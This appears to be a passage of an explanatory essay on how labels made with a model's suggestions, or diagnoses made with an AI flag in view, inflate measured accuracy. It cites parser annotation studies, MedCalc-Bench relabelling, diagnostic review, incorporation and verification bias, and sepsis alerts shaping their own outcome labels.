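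But each parser also scored higher on the other's corrected output than on the human gold, by 2.1 points for Turbo and 2.8 for RBG. The two parsers gave the same answer for 87.34% of words, and neither matched the human gold on more than 82.29%, so they must often have agreed with each other and differed from the human annotators. When a reviewer of the RBG output accepted one of these shared answers, Turbo's score rose too. Testing a model on labels that a different model suggested therefore removes only some of the inflation.

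These differences alone don't show which labels were right. The human gold labels contain errors, and a parser loses points wherever it is right and the people were wrong. So Berzak and colleagues needed the fifth person, who saw the competing labels in random order and ranked them without knowing where they came from.

The judges preferred the human gold to the corrected Turbo output in 64% of disagreements about heads and about 62% of those about relations. Against the corrected RBG output, the figures were 61% and 58%. The corrected parser output was therefore usually worse where it differed from the human gold, but the judges preferred it in more than a third of disagreements, so some of the parsers' extra accuracy points probably reflected correct parses.

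When a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, the judges preferred the human label in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the kind of label. When both parsers had given the approved answer, that preference fell to about 52% for both relations and parts of speech, and to 58% for heads, which was still statistically significant. The shared part of the inflation therefore includes a good deal of real correction, while the model-specific part is mostly errors that reviewers failed to catch.

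### Larger effects on open-ended tasks

The students in that experiment had spent months applying detailed grammar rules. Many current datasets rely on people's looser judgements about text, which suggestions tend to influence more.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested this with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, online workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccination in New York and chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without a model's suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or the open model Llama 3.1, either in a list below the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

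When people worked alone, their majority labels included 40% of the themes GPT-4 gave. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. Workers who saw suggestions failed the experiment's comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they do not seem to have simply stopped reading.

To see what this did to the models' scores, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used F1, a standard measure for tasks in which most labels do not apply to most cases. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's labels that the model gave:

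F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 when the two sets of labels are identical, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison using its own suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both tests, so the whole increase came from changing the human labels they were compared with.

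The increase varied considerably between themes. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.82 for trust and relationships with community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of life after the pandemic. This roughly fits the formula for yes-or-no tasks, since a suggestion can add little to the score where the model and unaided readers already agree.

The two models' labels also matched each other more closely than either model's labels matched the people's. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 with GPT-4's labels as the reference. As with the parsers, a test set built from one model's suggestions would probably inflate the other model's score.

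The suggestions also changed the results enough that a health department planning a campaign could draw quite different lessons from them. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motive on the list. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied it for second most common.

In an earlier experiment, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a similar movement even among four experts in international policy. The experts read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and assigned topics to each paragraph from a list of 20. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already marked. Together, they covered four transcripts in both conditions.

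The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its topics. When the reference was changed from the labels they made alone to the labels they made after seeing its topics, GPT-4's precision rose from 44.0% to 71.4% and its recall from 57.7% to 79.5%.

With only four people and four transcripts, the averages are rough. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 29% to 84%, while another's rose only from 60% to 62%. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but they calculated it by treating every paragraph as a separate observation, and paragraphs labelled by the same person are not independent. Agreement rose for all four experts and for all four transcripts, but the experiment can't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

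### When a model's mistakes lower other models' scores

The formula for the rival model implies that a model's errors can also make other models look worse. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether language models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes. One such score, LACE, estimates a patient's risk of readmission from the length of their hospital stay, whether the admission was an emergency, their other illnesses and their recent emergency visits.

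GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note in the benchmark, and scripts then calculated the score. The 1,047 test cases were also reviewed by hand, but many answers were still wrong. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and the script for another score counted the same finding twice. Some questions could not be answered because the notes lacked the necessary information.

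Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each score without access to the original label. The copies' answers matched closely enough to give a new label for 887 test cases, and in 220 of these it differed from the original by more than 5%. For another 66 cases, the copies classified the score as impossible to calculate. So at least 27% of the test cases probably have a wrong label or no calculable score.

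To check whether the new labels from Gemini were better than the old ones from GPT-4, three doctors worked through 50 of the disputed cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels in 37 cases and the old ones in ten. The researchers had picked cases in which the two labels differed most, so the old labels are much more accurate across the whole benchmark than ten out of 50 suggests. Only one doctor looked at each case, and doctors make mistakes, but the gap is wide enough to clearly favour the new labels.

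In a revision of the paper, the researchers scored four leading models of early 2026. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher on the corrected ones. They had often lost points for right answers because GPT-4 or a script had made a mistake in 2024. Some of the increase could come from tendencies the newer models share with Gemini, which produced most of the corrected labels.

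GPT-4 had scored only 50.9% on the original benchmark in the test that the benchmark's authors published, even though it had helped to make the labels. Its answers could differ from the labels because those combined GPT-4's reading of the notes with scripts for the arithmetic, whereas in the test GPT-4 had to do the whole calculation.

Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. The researchers trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the same 4,593 cases, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, both answered 28% of the doctors' 50 cases correctly. Both improved, but the copy trained on the original labels improved much less. Towards the end of training, it averaged 38.4%, while the other averaged 51.9%.

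The 13.5-point difference is larger than one should expect elsewhere, because the old and new labels disagreed on all 50 of these cases. The difference was 8.7 points across all 887 relabelled cases, but the new labels were the reference there, which favoured the copy trained on labels from the same source. The difference was about one point on other medical tests, including two later versions of the benchmark.

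### Why agreement between annotators is weak evidence

Dataset builders often report how well their annotators agree as evidence that the labels are right. This makes sense when annotators work separately and make unrelated mistakes, but not when they have all seen the same suggestions, like the students who labelled tweets with a model's help.

Consider again the model that is right 80% of the time. Two blind labellers who each make 5% errors on a yes-or-no task will give the same answer in

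0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of cases. Now take two reviewers who keep 98% of the model's right answers but catch only a fifth of its wrong ones. They give the same answer in

0.80 × (0.98² + 0.02²) + 0.20 × (0.20² + 0.80²) = 90.5%

of cases as well. The blind labels are right 95% of the time and the reviewed ones only 82% of the time, yet someone who looked at the agreement rates could not tell the two datasets apart. The model would score 94% on the reviewed labels.

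Taking a majority vote among more annotators removes mistakes that people make separately, but it can strengthen a mistake they share. Suppose each of five people, working alone, has a 30% chance of choosing a doubtful theme. At least three of them will then choose it 16% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 60%, a majority will choose the theme 68% of the time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, all five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked alone and on up to 38% when the form highlighted those themes.

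The same pattern appears in work on grammar. Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Mitchell Marcus and colleagues, in which annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Editing the same output can also create disagreement, if one annotator follows a bad suggestion and the other rejects it. An agreement rate from such a project is therefore hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

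Agreement between people can rise without their adopting the model's judgements. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 volunteers to mark events in surveillance videos and say whether each was normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos alone and five in which a model had already marked the events. On a chance-corrected scale from 0 to 1, average agreement between pairs of volunteers rose from 0.62 to 0.67.

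Most of this increase seems to have come from timing. The spread in when people marked the end of an event fell from 2.1 seconds to 1.2, while the variety of labels they gave hardly changed. They left only 24% of the model's segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled half. If the only effect was to stop people from disagreeing about the exact second a fight ended, the labels lost little useful information.

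In the study by Gutiérrez and colleagues, the volunteers deleted none of the suggested segments, so the model may have determined which events they considered. In 25 of the 30 videos, the assisted segments also fitted the model's own way of grouping images better than the unassisted ones did. Assisted and unassisted labels were about equally close to a consensus of all the volunteers (0.64 and 0.63), but that consensus included the assisted labels, so the comparison can't show whether the suggestions had moved everyone away from what they would otherwise have said.

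In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), a language model labelled a dataset of Polish texts for 24 emotions and other qualities, and two people checked some of its labels. They first reviewed 40 fragments with the model's labels visible, and agreed with the model and with each other between 70% and 80% of the time. When the researchers then hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels again for the remaining 160 fragments.

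The published agreement scores between the model and the two people are 0.82 and 0.80, slightly above the 0.79 between the two people. Langner and colleagues present these scores as evidence that the model's labels match human judgement. The blind trial suggests the scores may be roughly right, but the paper doesn't give the blind scores, and two annotators and a small set of fragments are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

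### Could the assisted labels be better?

A defender of confirmed labels can reply that the labels people produce alone are a poor standard. If suggestions help people notice what they would have missed, as happened with some of the chest X-ray readers, the model's higher score is justified.

In 1993, Marcus and colleagues found that labels made by correcting a program's output were more accurate than labels people made from scratch, and many later projects followed their method. When Berzak and colleagues repeated the comparison, they had a second person review the labels made from scratch, and those labels were more accurate than the corrected ones. The corrected labels in the 1993 experiment may therefore have been more accurate partly because they got a second look that the other labels did not.

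A more recent study of Czech supports the defender. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, had four annotators analyse the grammar of newspaper text, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser's output. Without other aids, they chose the right head and relation for 95.0% of words when correcting the parser and 94.5% when working from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the whole experiment, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting the parser.

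Two of the four annotations of each text began with the parser's output and two did not, and the people who wrote the guidelines settled any differences. This would have revealed a parser error that only the assisted annotators accepted, but not an error that all four made, because nobody re-examined the words on which they agreed. The parser was also better suited to its task than those in the English experiment, which left fewer mistakes for annotators to accept. It had scored about 91% on similar text beforehand, while the English parsers scored 82% on learners' essays.

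Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, checked in another way whether suggestions lead people astray. Experts in medicine and teaching marked the steps of reasoning in students' explanations of a diagnosis, such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Some experts saw a model's suggestions and others never did. If the suggestions had pulled the first group away from normal expert judgement, its members should have agreed less with the unassisted experts than the unassisted experts agreed with each other. They did not agree noticeably less. In teaching, the average agreement was 0.68 between the groups and 0.69 within the unassisted group.

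The researchers conclude that the bias was negligible, which is fair for studying students' reasoning but not for judging how good the model is. In one round with the teaching texts, the model's agreement was 0.54 with experts who had seen its suggestions and 0.40 with those who had not. Over all the rounds with suggestions, the difference was around 0.1. In medicine, part of the difference remained in the next round, when nobody saw suggestions. People who have worked with a model before may therefore still be influenced by it when its output is hidden.

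Schulz and colleagues thus show that assisted labels can be about as good as unassisted ones and still give the model too high a score. They can even be better, like those of the doctor who sensibly copied every flag. Suppose the blind labeller in the first example is wrong 15% of the time instead of 5%. The confirmed labels are right in 88.4% of cases, so they are now more accurate than the blind ones, but the model's true accuracy is still 80%. The score depends on whether the remaining label errors are also the model's errors.

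This model would score only 71% against the blind labels, which is further from its true accuracy of 80% than 88.4% is. But the errors in blind labels are easier to correct for. Two blind labellers with unrelated mistakes would disagree in about a quarter of cases, and from that rate a researcher could work out that each is wrong about 15% of the time and adjust the score to 80%. To correct a score based on confirmed labels, the researcher has to know how many wrong suggestions the reviewers accepted, and can't work that out from how often the reviewers agree.

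Comparing the model's two scores therefore can't settle whether the assisted labels are better. Where assisted and blind labels differ, someone has to judge which is right without seeing the model's answer or knowing which label is which. The judges in the parser experiment did this, as did the doctors who rechecked the medical scores. If most of the labels that moved towards the model are right, the blind labels understated its accuracy, and if most are wrong, the assisted labels overstated it. The checker also needs a sample of cases where the two labels agree, because a mistake that the model shares with unaided people would otherwise go unnoticed.

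Medical scores can be checked against published formulas. The vaccine conversations are harder to check, because thoughtful readers can disagree about whether a speaker was "basing decisions on data". The four excerpts that unaided workers found may be too few, since a theme counted only if three of five people chose it, but 19 may be too many. Asking the speakers what they had meant would have been a better test than asking more people to review GPT-4's list.

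## Review bias and incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI. In studies of a new scan or blood test, the doctor who supplies the reference diagnosis has often already seen the test's result. By 1978 the American physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein had pointed to published studies where this might have happened. Methodologists have since named several forms of the problem, tried to measure them and written checklists for finding them.

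### Diagnostic review bias

Researchers usually report a test's accuracy as two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a test for pneumonia gives the following results in 200 patients, when a radiologist who has not seen the test result supplies the reference diagnosis:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
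|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 70 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Test negative | 30 false negatives | 80 true negatives |

Sensitivity is 70/100 = 70%, and specificity is 80/100 = 80%.

Now suppose the radiologist reads the same films with the test result in view, and sides with the test in 10 of the 30 false negatives and 5 of the 20 false positives. The ten patients become true negatives and the five become true positives:

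| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 75 | 15 |
| Test negative | 20 | 90 |

Sensitivity is now 75/95 = 78.9% and specificity is 90/105 = 85.7%, although the test gave every patient the same result as before. Either kind of switch raises both figures, because it removes an error from one column and adds a correct answer to the other. Switching only the ten false negatives would have raised sensitivity to 77.8% and specificity to 81.8%.

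This is diagnostic review bias, which arises when someone interprets the reference standard knowing the index test's result. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that a positive result may lead the person reading the reference images to search them more carefully for disease. The example assumes that the blind readings were correct. If some were wrong, part of the increase would be justified, as with the corrected parser output.

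Pavlou and colleagues use a real example from Ransohoff and Feinstein. In 1975 a team tested Doppler ultrasound, which detects blood flow, on patients who might have clots in their leg veins. They compared the results with venograms, which are X-rays of veins filled with dye. Reading a venogram takes judgement, and the team did not say whether the readers had worked independently of the ultrasound results. Knowing those results could have influenced how they read the venograms, but there is no evidence that it did.

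The opposite mistake, test review bias, occurs when someone interprets the index test while knowing the reference result. This can't happen when an AI model receives only the film, but it can when a doctor interprets the model's output.

### Incorporation bias

Incorporation bias arises when the index test is part of the reference standard. It can raise a test's measured accuracy without influencing anyone's judgement. For example, a research team might record pneumonia whenever at least two of three findings are positive: a laboratory result, a physical examination and an AI flag. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the flag will match the final diagnosis in 84% of patients, although it is right in only 80%.

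If the team replaces the flag with a coin toss, the coin is right about half of the patients but matches the final diagnosis in

(0.50 × 0.96) + (0.50 × 0.36) = 66%

of them. When the coin happens to be right, the diagnosis goes against it only if both other findings are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. When the coin is wrong, the diagnosis goes against it only if both other findings are right, which happens 64% of the time. The doctor who examines the patient need never see the coin, and a clerk could apply the rule.

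The reference standard is often a clinician's overall judgement, and clinicians use whatever results they have. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a 2008 study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect shunts that have stopped working in children. Shunts are tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the same images. If they decided not to operate on a child with a blocked shunt because the images looked normal, the missed blockage would count as a correct negative. The researchers acknowledged that they might have overestimated sensitivity, but they had no independent standard to use instead.

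### Verification bias

Verification bias occurs when the index test's result affects which patients get the reference standard, or which version of it they get. It can occur even when the readings are perfectly accurate and blind, because some patients don't have a reference reading.

Suppose all 90 patients with positive tests in the first table get a CT scan, but only 22 of the 110 with negative tests do. If doctors choose those 22 at random, the researchers can expect to see 6 of the 30 false negatives and 16 of the 80 true negatives. Sensitivity then appears to be 70/76 = 92%, and specificity 16/36 = 44%. Review bias raised both figures, but this selective scanning raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The same bias arises when only patients whom a model has flagged get a CT scan, which is one of the problems on the evidence path.

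Researchers can sometimes undo this kind of bias. In the example, multiplying the 6 and the 16 by five restores the original table. Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar correction for SPECT, a scan of blood flow in the heart. Doctors are more likely to order angiography, the reference standard for coronary artery disease, after an abnormal scan. In one study, correction lowered SPECT's sensitivity from 98% to 65% and raised its specificity from 13% to 67%. Such corrections depend on unverified patients being similar to verified patients with the same test result. If doctors choose the patients with negative tests who look most ill for verification, the multiplication will overstate the number of missed cases.

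Sometimes every patient gets a reference diagnosis, but the method differs between patients. In a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had angiography, which found no embolism in 91%. The researchers followed the other 74 for a year and found no sign of an embolism. Counting those 74 as free of embolism raises the share without one to 96%. The researchers concluded that the true share was between 91% and 96%, probably closer to 96%.

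### Police officers who recognise drugs

American police forces train some officers as Drug Recognition Experts. They question and examine a driver, then give an opinion on whether a drug has impaired the driver and what kind of drug it was. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, examined the three studies that American prosecutors commonly cite as evidence of the officers' accuracy: a laboratory experiment by Bigelow, a field study by Compton, and a field study by Adler.

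The field studies tested drivers' blood or urine, but a drug can remain in the body long after its effects have worn off. The researchers therefore relied partly on the police evaluation, which included a roadside sobriety test, to show that the drivers were impaired. This introduced incorporation bias, because the sobriety test served as both index test and reference standard. The bias affects the claim that drivers were impaired, but not the claim that they had taken drugs, which a laboratory checked separately. Kane also finds incorporation bias in the laboratory experiment, but this is less convincing because Bigelow counted volunteers as impaired if they had been given a drug, regardless of how they performed on the sobriety test.

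The field studies also had verification bias. With few exceptions, the laboratory tested only drivers whom the officers had judged to be impaired by drugs, so nobody knows how many impaired drivers the officers missed. Compton reported that when officers said a driver had taken drugs other than alcohol, the laboratory found such drugs 94% of the time. But the officers said this about all 173 drivers in the sample, and 162 of them had such drugs in their blood. Kane points out that an officer who tossed a coin for each driver would also have been right about 94% of the time when the coin came up "drugs".

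In the laboratory experiment, officers knew which categories of drug the volunteers might have taken. Kane counts this as test review bias, because it narrowed the officers' choices. In the field studies, the officers gave their opinions before the toxicology results arrived. Kane still finds review bias, because the researchers counted a driver as a success if the officer named one drug correctly, even if the officer got others wrong. This exaggerates the officers' accuracy, but it is better described as lenient scoring, because it didn't change how anyone read a test.

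### How large the effects are

To measure these biases across many tests, researchers use the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = (true positives × true negatives) / (false positives × false negatives).

For the 200 patients, the diagnostic odds ratio is 9.3 with the blind radiologist and 22.5 with the unblinded one. Dividing the second by the first gives a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 2.4. A relative ratio above 1 means that studies with a given flaw report higher accuracy than studies of the same test without it.

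Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated such ratios from 184 studies of 218 tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer and colleagues had used. Their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows:

| Feature of the study | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
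|---|---|---|
| Readers not fully blind | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| Index test part of the reference standard | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Different reference standards for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Reference standard for only some patients | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

The estimates for blinding and incorporation are mostly above 1, but the evidence is weak. In the 200-patient example, we'd expect a ratio of 1.1 if the unblinded radiologist sided with the test in about one in thirty disagreements. The top of that interval, 1.6, corresponds to about one in six, which would raise sensitivity from 70% to about 75% and specificity from 80% to about 84%. So the later study is compatible with unblinded reading having no average effect, or one large enough to matter. The interval for incorporation is even wider, because only 24 of the 487 studies had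 that flaw.

The uncertainty has several causes. In 216 of the studies, Rutjes and colleagues could not tell whether the readers were blind. Their category for incomplete blinding also combines diagnostic review bias with test review bias, so they have no separate estimate for either. Studies without blinding may also differ from the others in ways that a statistical adjustment misses. Rutjes and colleagues allowed a flaw to have different effects on different tests, which partly explains why their intervals are wider than those from the earlier, smaller study.

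A bias can also leave the odds ratio unchanged. When doctors scanned only a fifth of the patients with negative tests, sensitivity rose by 22 points and specificity fell by 36, but the odds ratio stayed at 9.3. So the values close to 1 in the bottom row of the table don't show that partial verification is harmless. This is less of a problem for diagnostic review bias, which usually moves sensitivity and specificity in the same direction.

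*Methodological quality of test accuracy studies included in systematic reviews in obstetrics and gynaecology* (Morris, Selman and colleagues, 2011) analysed 300 studies and found no single design flaw that clearly changed measured accuracy. But fewer than half of those studies reported that the people who interpreted the reference standard were blind to the index test. *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria* (Fontela, Pant Pai and colleagues, 2009) found that only 22 of 90 studies had clearly avoided diagnostic review bias, although 88 had avoided incorporation bias. Many of the remaining studies may have used blind readers without reporting it, in which case comparing "blind" studies with the rest will understate the effect of blinding.

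These averages are small compared with the effects in the experiments with radiologists and annotators, but those experiments deliberately included many wrong suggestions and often used cases that called for difficult judgements. The reference standards in the 90 infectious-disease studies were mostly laboratory methods, such as sputum cultures and antibody tests, which leave less room for a reader to be swayed. An average across many kinds of test could also hide a large effect on difficult X-rays. Rutjes and colleagues found that the effect of blinding hardly varied between groups of studies, which counts against this possibility, but only weakly because so many studies left out the relevant details.

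### What the checklists require

Researchers use STARD to write up a study of a diagnostic test and QUADAS to judge studies by others. STARD requires researchers to disclose whether readers were blinded but does not require blinding, so they can comply fully by reporting that the readers were unblinded.

The original QUADAS, from 2003, has 14 questions for reviewers. One is whether the reference standard was independent of the index test, and another is whether the person interpreting the reference standard knew the index result. Two more are about verification. QUADAS-2, from 2011, groups such questions under patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and study flow and timing.

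Applying the questions requires thinking about how a result could influence the reference standard. Mutepfa, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *Can we trust published evidence on point-of-care tests for cholesterol?*, used QUADAS-2 to assess studies of portable cholesterol tests. They judged that one study had introduced review bias by sending the portable device's results to the participants' doctors. But the reference standard was a laboratory measurement of cholesterol in a blood sample, and it is hard to see how the doctors' knowledge could have changed it unless the laboratory also knew the device's results.

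The AI version of STARD appeared in 2025, and more than 240 people took part in developing it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). The checklist, as copied in the protocol for *AUDIT-AI*, has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are revised. The blinding requirement is the same as in the 2015 version. Under other items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers report who annotated the data, how experienced the annotators were, and whether they worked during normal clinical care or afterwards. Researchers also report any treatment between the index test and the reference standard, and whether the model's outputs are stored and open to audit.

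These details would help a reader work out whether the labels came from doctors who had seen a model's output. But the blinding item covers only the index test. Suppose a hospital tests version 2 of a model against diagnoses that doctors made with version 1 on the screen. The researchers could truthfully report that nobody had seen version 2's results. Yet if the doctors had accepted a mistake by version 1 and version 2 made the same mistake, version 2 would be scored as correct. A careful answer to the item on annotation would reveal that the doctors had seen version 1's output, but the item does not specifically mention earlier models.

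*QUADAS-3* (2026) is the successor to QUADAS-2 and covers diagnostic tests in general, not only AI. Reviewers now describe the ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. In the University of Bristol's outline, a "Target condition" domain replaces the reference standard domain. Judging estimates separately suits AI studies well because a team may score the same model against both routine diagnoses and a blind panel, and review bias may affect only the first score.

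### A diagnosis confirmed with the AI result on screen

Return to the doctor who writes "pneumonia" with a flag beside the film. Which bias this creates depends on how the doctor uses the flag:

| How the doctor reaches the diagnosis | Risk of review bias | Incorporation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Records only what the film shows, with the flag in view | Yes | No |
| Applies a fixed rule that counts the flag as one finding, after assessing the other findings blind | No | Yes |
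| Weighs the flag together with the film and the symptoms | Yes | Yes |
| Records a final diagnosis before the flag appears | No | No |

The third row is probably the most common in ordinary practice. The flag may change how the doctor reads the film and also count as a separate reason to diagnose pneumonia, and researchers can't separate the two effects from the record alone. Incorporation is more direct when a system fills in the diagnosis for the doctor to accept with one click, because the model's output becomes the reference standard unless the doctor changes it.

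The distinction still matters because the two biases need different fixes. If the doctor was supposed to report only what the film shows, hiding the flag removes the review bias and leaves the definition of the diagnosis unchanged. If the flag is one of the findings that define the diagnosis, hiding it leaves the definition incomplete, so the researchers have to choose a different reference standard.

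Neither step corrects verification bias, because unflagged patients may still have no CT scan to read. The two steps also don't undo the effect of treatment that the flag prompted before the researchers established the diagnosis. This problem is more serious with clinical alerts.

### When the best diagnosis needs the test

For some conditions, leaving the test being studied out of the reference standard makes the standard worse. Sepsis in newborn babies is one of the hardest cases. A blood culture can miss the infection if the sample is too small or the baby has already had antibiotics, and the symptoms resemble those of other illnesses. So doctors also look at blood markers of inflammation, such as C-reactive protein (CRP).

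Chiesa, Pacifico and colleagues (2015), in *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a newer marker. In ten of them, the reference standard included a competing marker such as CRP. Including CRP is sensible when diagnosing a sick baby, but it gives CRP an unfair advantage in any comparison with procalcitonin, just as the Turbo parser had an advantage on labels made from its own output. It could also favour procalcitonin if inflammation without infection raises both markers in the same babies. Only two of the 18 studies reported whether the readers were blind. Procalcitonin's measured sensitivity ranged from 47% to 100%, but the studies also differed in when they took blood and what level they counted as positive, so the whole range can't be attributed to incorporation bias.

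One solution is to make two diagnoses. Doctors use every result, including the new test's, to decide on treatment, and researchers score the new test against a second diagnosis made without it. The second diagnosis will be wrong more often than the first. If its mistakes are unrelated to the test's, a reasonably good test will look worse than it is, as it did against the blind labels with 5% errors.

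Researchers can also show how much the accuracy estimate depends on cases that doctors can't diagnose without the test. Suppose that in 160 of 200 patients, the other evidence is enough for a firm diagnosis, and an AI flag matches it in 132. The doctors can't diagnose the remaining 40 without the flag. The flag's accuracy is then between 132/200 = 66%, if it is wrong about all 40, and 172/200 = 86%, if it is right about all of them. If the doctors follow the flag in those 40 cases, the team will report 86%, the highest figure the evidence allows. Leaving these patients out gives 132/160 = 82.5%, but only for the easier cases.

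Pavlou and colleagues describe a similar calculation in a study of scans for appendicitis, where 63 of 589 patients had no final diagnosis. The researchers calculated accuracy once as if all 63 had appendicitis and once as if none did. For the AI flag, a range of 66% to 86% may be too wide to help a hospital much in choosing a model. Evidence that doesn't depend on the flag, such as a CT scan for all 40 patients or a blind panel's verdict, would narrow the range.

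## Clinical alerts that trigger the actions later counted as the outcome

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Hundreds of American hospitals use software that scans patients' records for early signs of it and alerts the staff. After an alert, doctors may order blood tests and start antibiotics. Researchers who later measure the software's accuracy usually use hospital records to determine who had sepsis, and they look partly for those same two actions, so an alert can prompt the actions that make it look correct.

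### How doctors' orders become a sepsis label

Many recent studies use Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Records don't directly show what a doctor suspected, so researchers infer it from the doctor's orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, starting within a set time of the culture order. They defined organ dysfunction as a rise of two or more points on a standard organ failure scale around the same time.

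A culture counts toward this label whether or not it grows bacteria, and a septic patient whom nobody treats is labeled as not having sepsis.

Suppose an alert goes off for 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 100 have organ dysfunction. If the alert is hidden from doctors and they order cultures and antibiotics for 12 of the 30, those 12 meet the definition and the alert is right 12% of the time. If seeing the alert leads doctors to order them for 24, it appears to be right 24% of the time, although the same people are infected. The alert also seems to miss fewer cases. If eight of the other 900 patients meet the definition, the alert finds 12 of 20 cases (60%) when hidden and 24 of 32 (75%) when visible.

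Some of the 12 extra labels may be correct, because the alert may have led doctors to infections they would otherwise have missed. If 18 of the 30 patients really have sepsis, the alert's true figure is 18%, so the figure from the records is too low when the alert is hidden and too high when doctors can see it. This is the evidence path. It is close to incorporation bias, except that the alert enters the definition through the doctor's orders.

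The starting figure of 12% is realistic. Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, ran a model over old records from a hospital in St. Louis, so no doctor saw its alerts. It would have raised an alert in 3,532 hospital stays, and 11.0% of these patients later met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Only 39% ever had a relevant culture, so visible alerts could have prompted many more cultures.

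Yu and colleagues also report a broader measure of success. Within 48 hours of the simulated alert, 6.9% of the patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, but 29.1% had some sepsis-related treatment, test or outcome, most often a culture. Because doctors did not see the alert, the broader measure shows how often they became concerned on their own. If they had seen it, the measure would have counted their responses to the alert as evidence that it was right.

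Some hospitals connect alerts closely to orders. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes sepsis alerts that link directly to a ready-made set of sepsis orders. In a study at Karolinska University Hospital, *Correlation of clinical sepsis definitions with microbiological characteristics*, staff took three sets of blood cultures from every patient who triggered the alert, so all of those patients met the culture requirement regardless of their doctors' judgment.

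A culture order may also be weak evidence that a doctor suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports that 80% of 659 children with an alert at admission had blood cultures, but staff formally managed only 8% as having sepsis. A precautionary response is less likely to meet a definition that requires more treatment. For example, the Adult Sepsis Event, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that 2.9% of 198,494 hospital visits met Sepsis-3 and 2.0% met the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

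### Models that pick up doctors' suspicions

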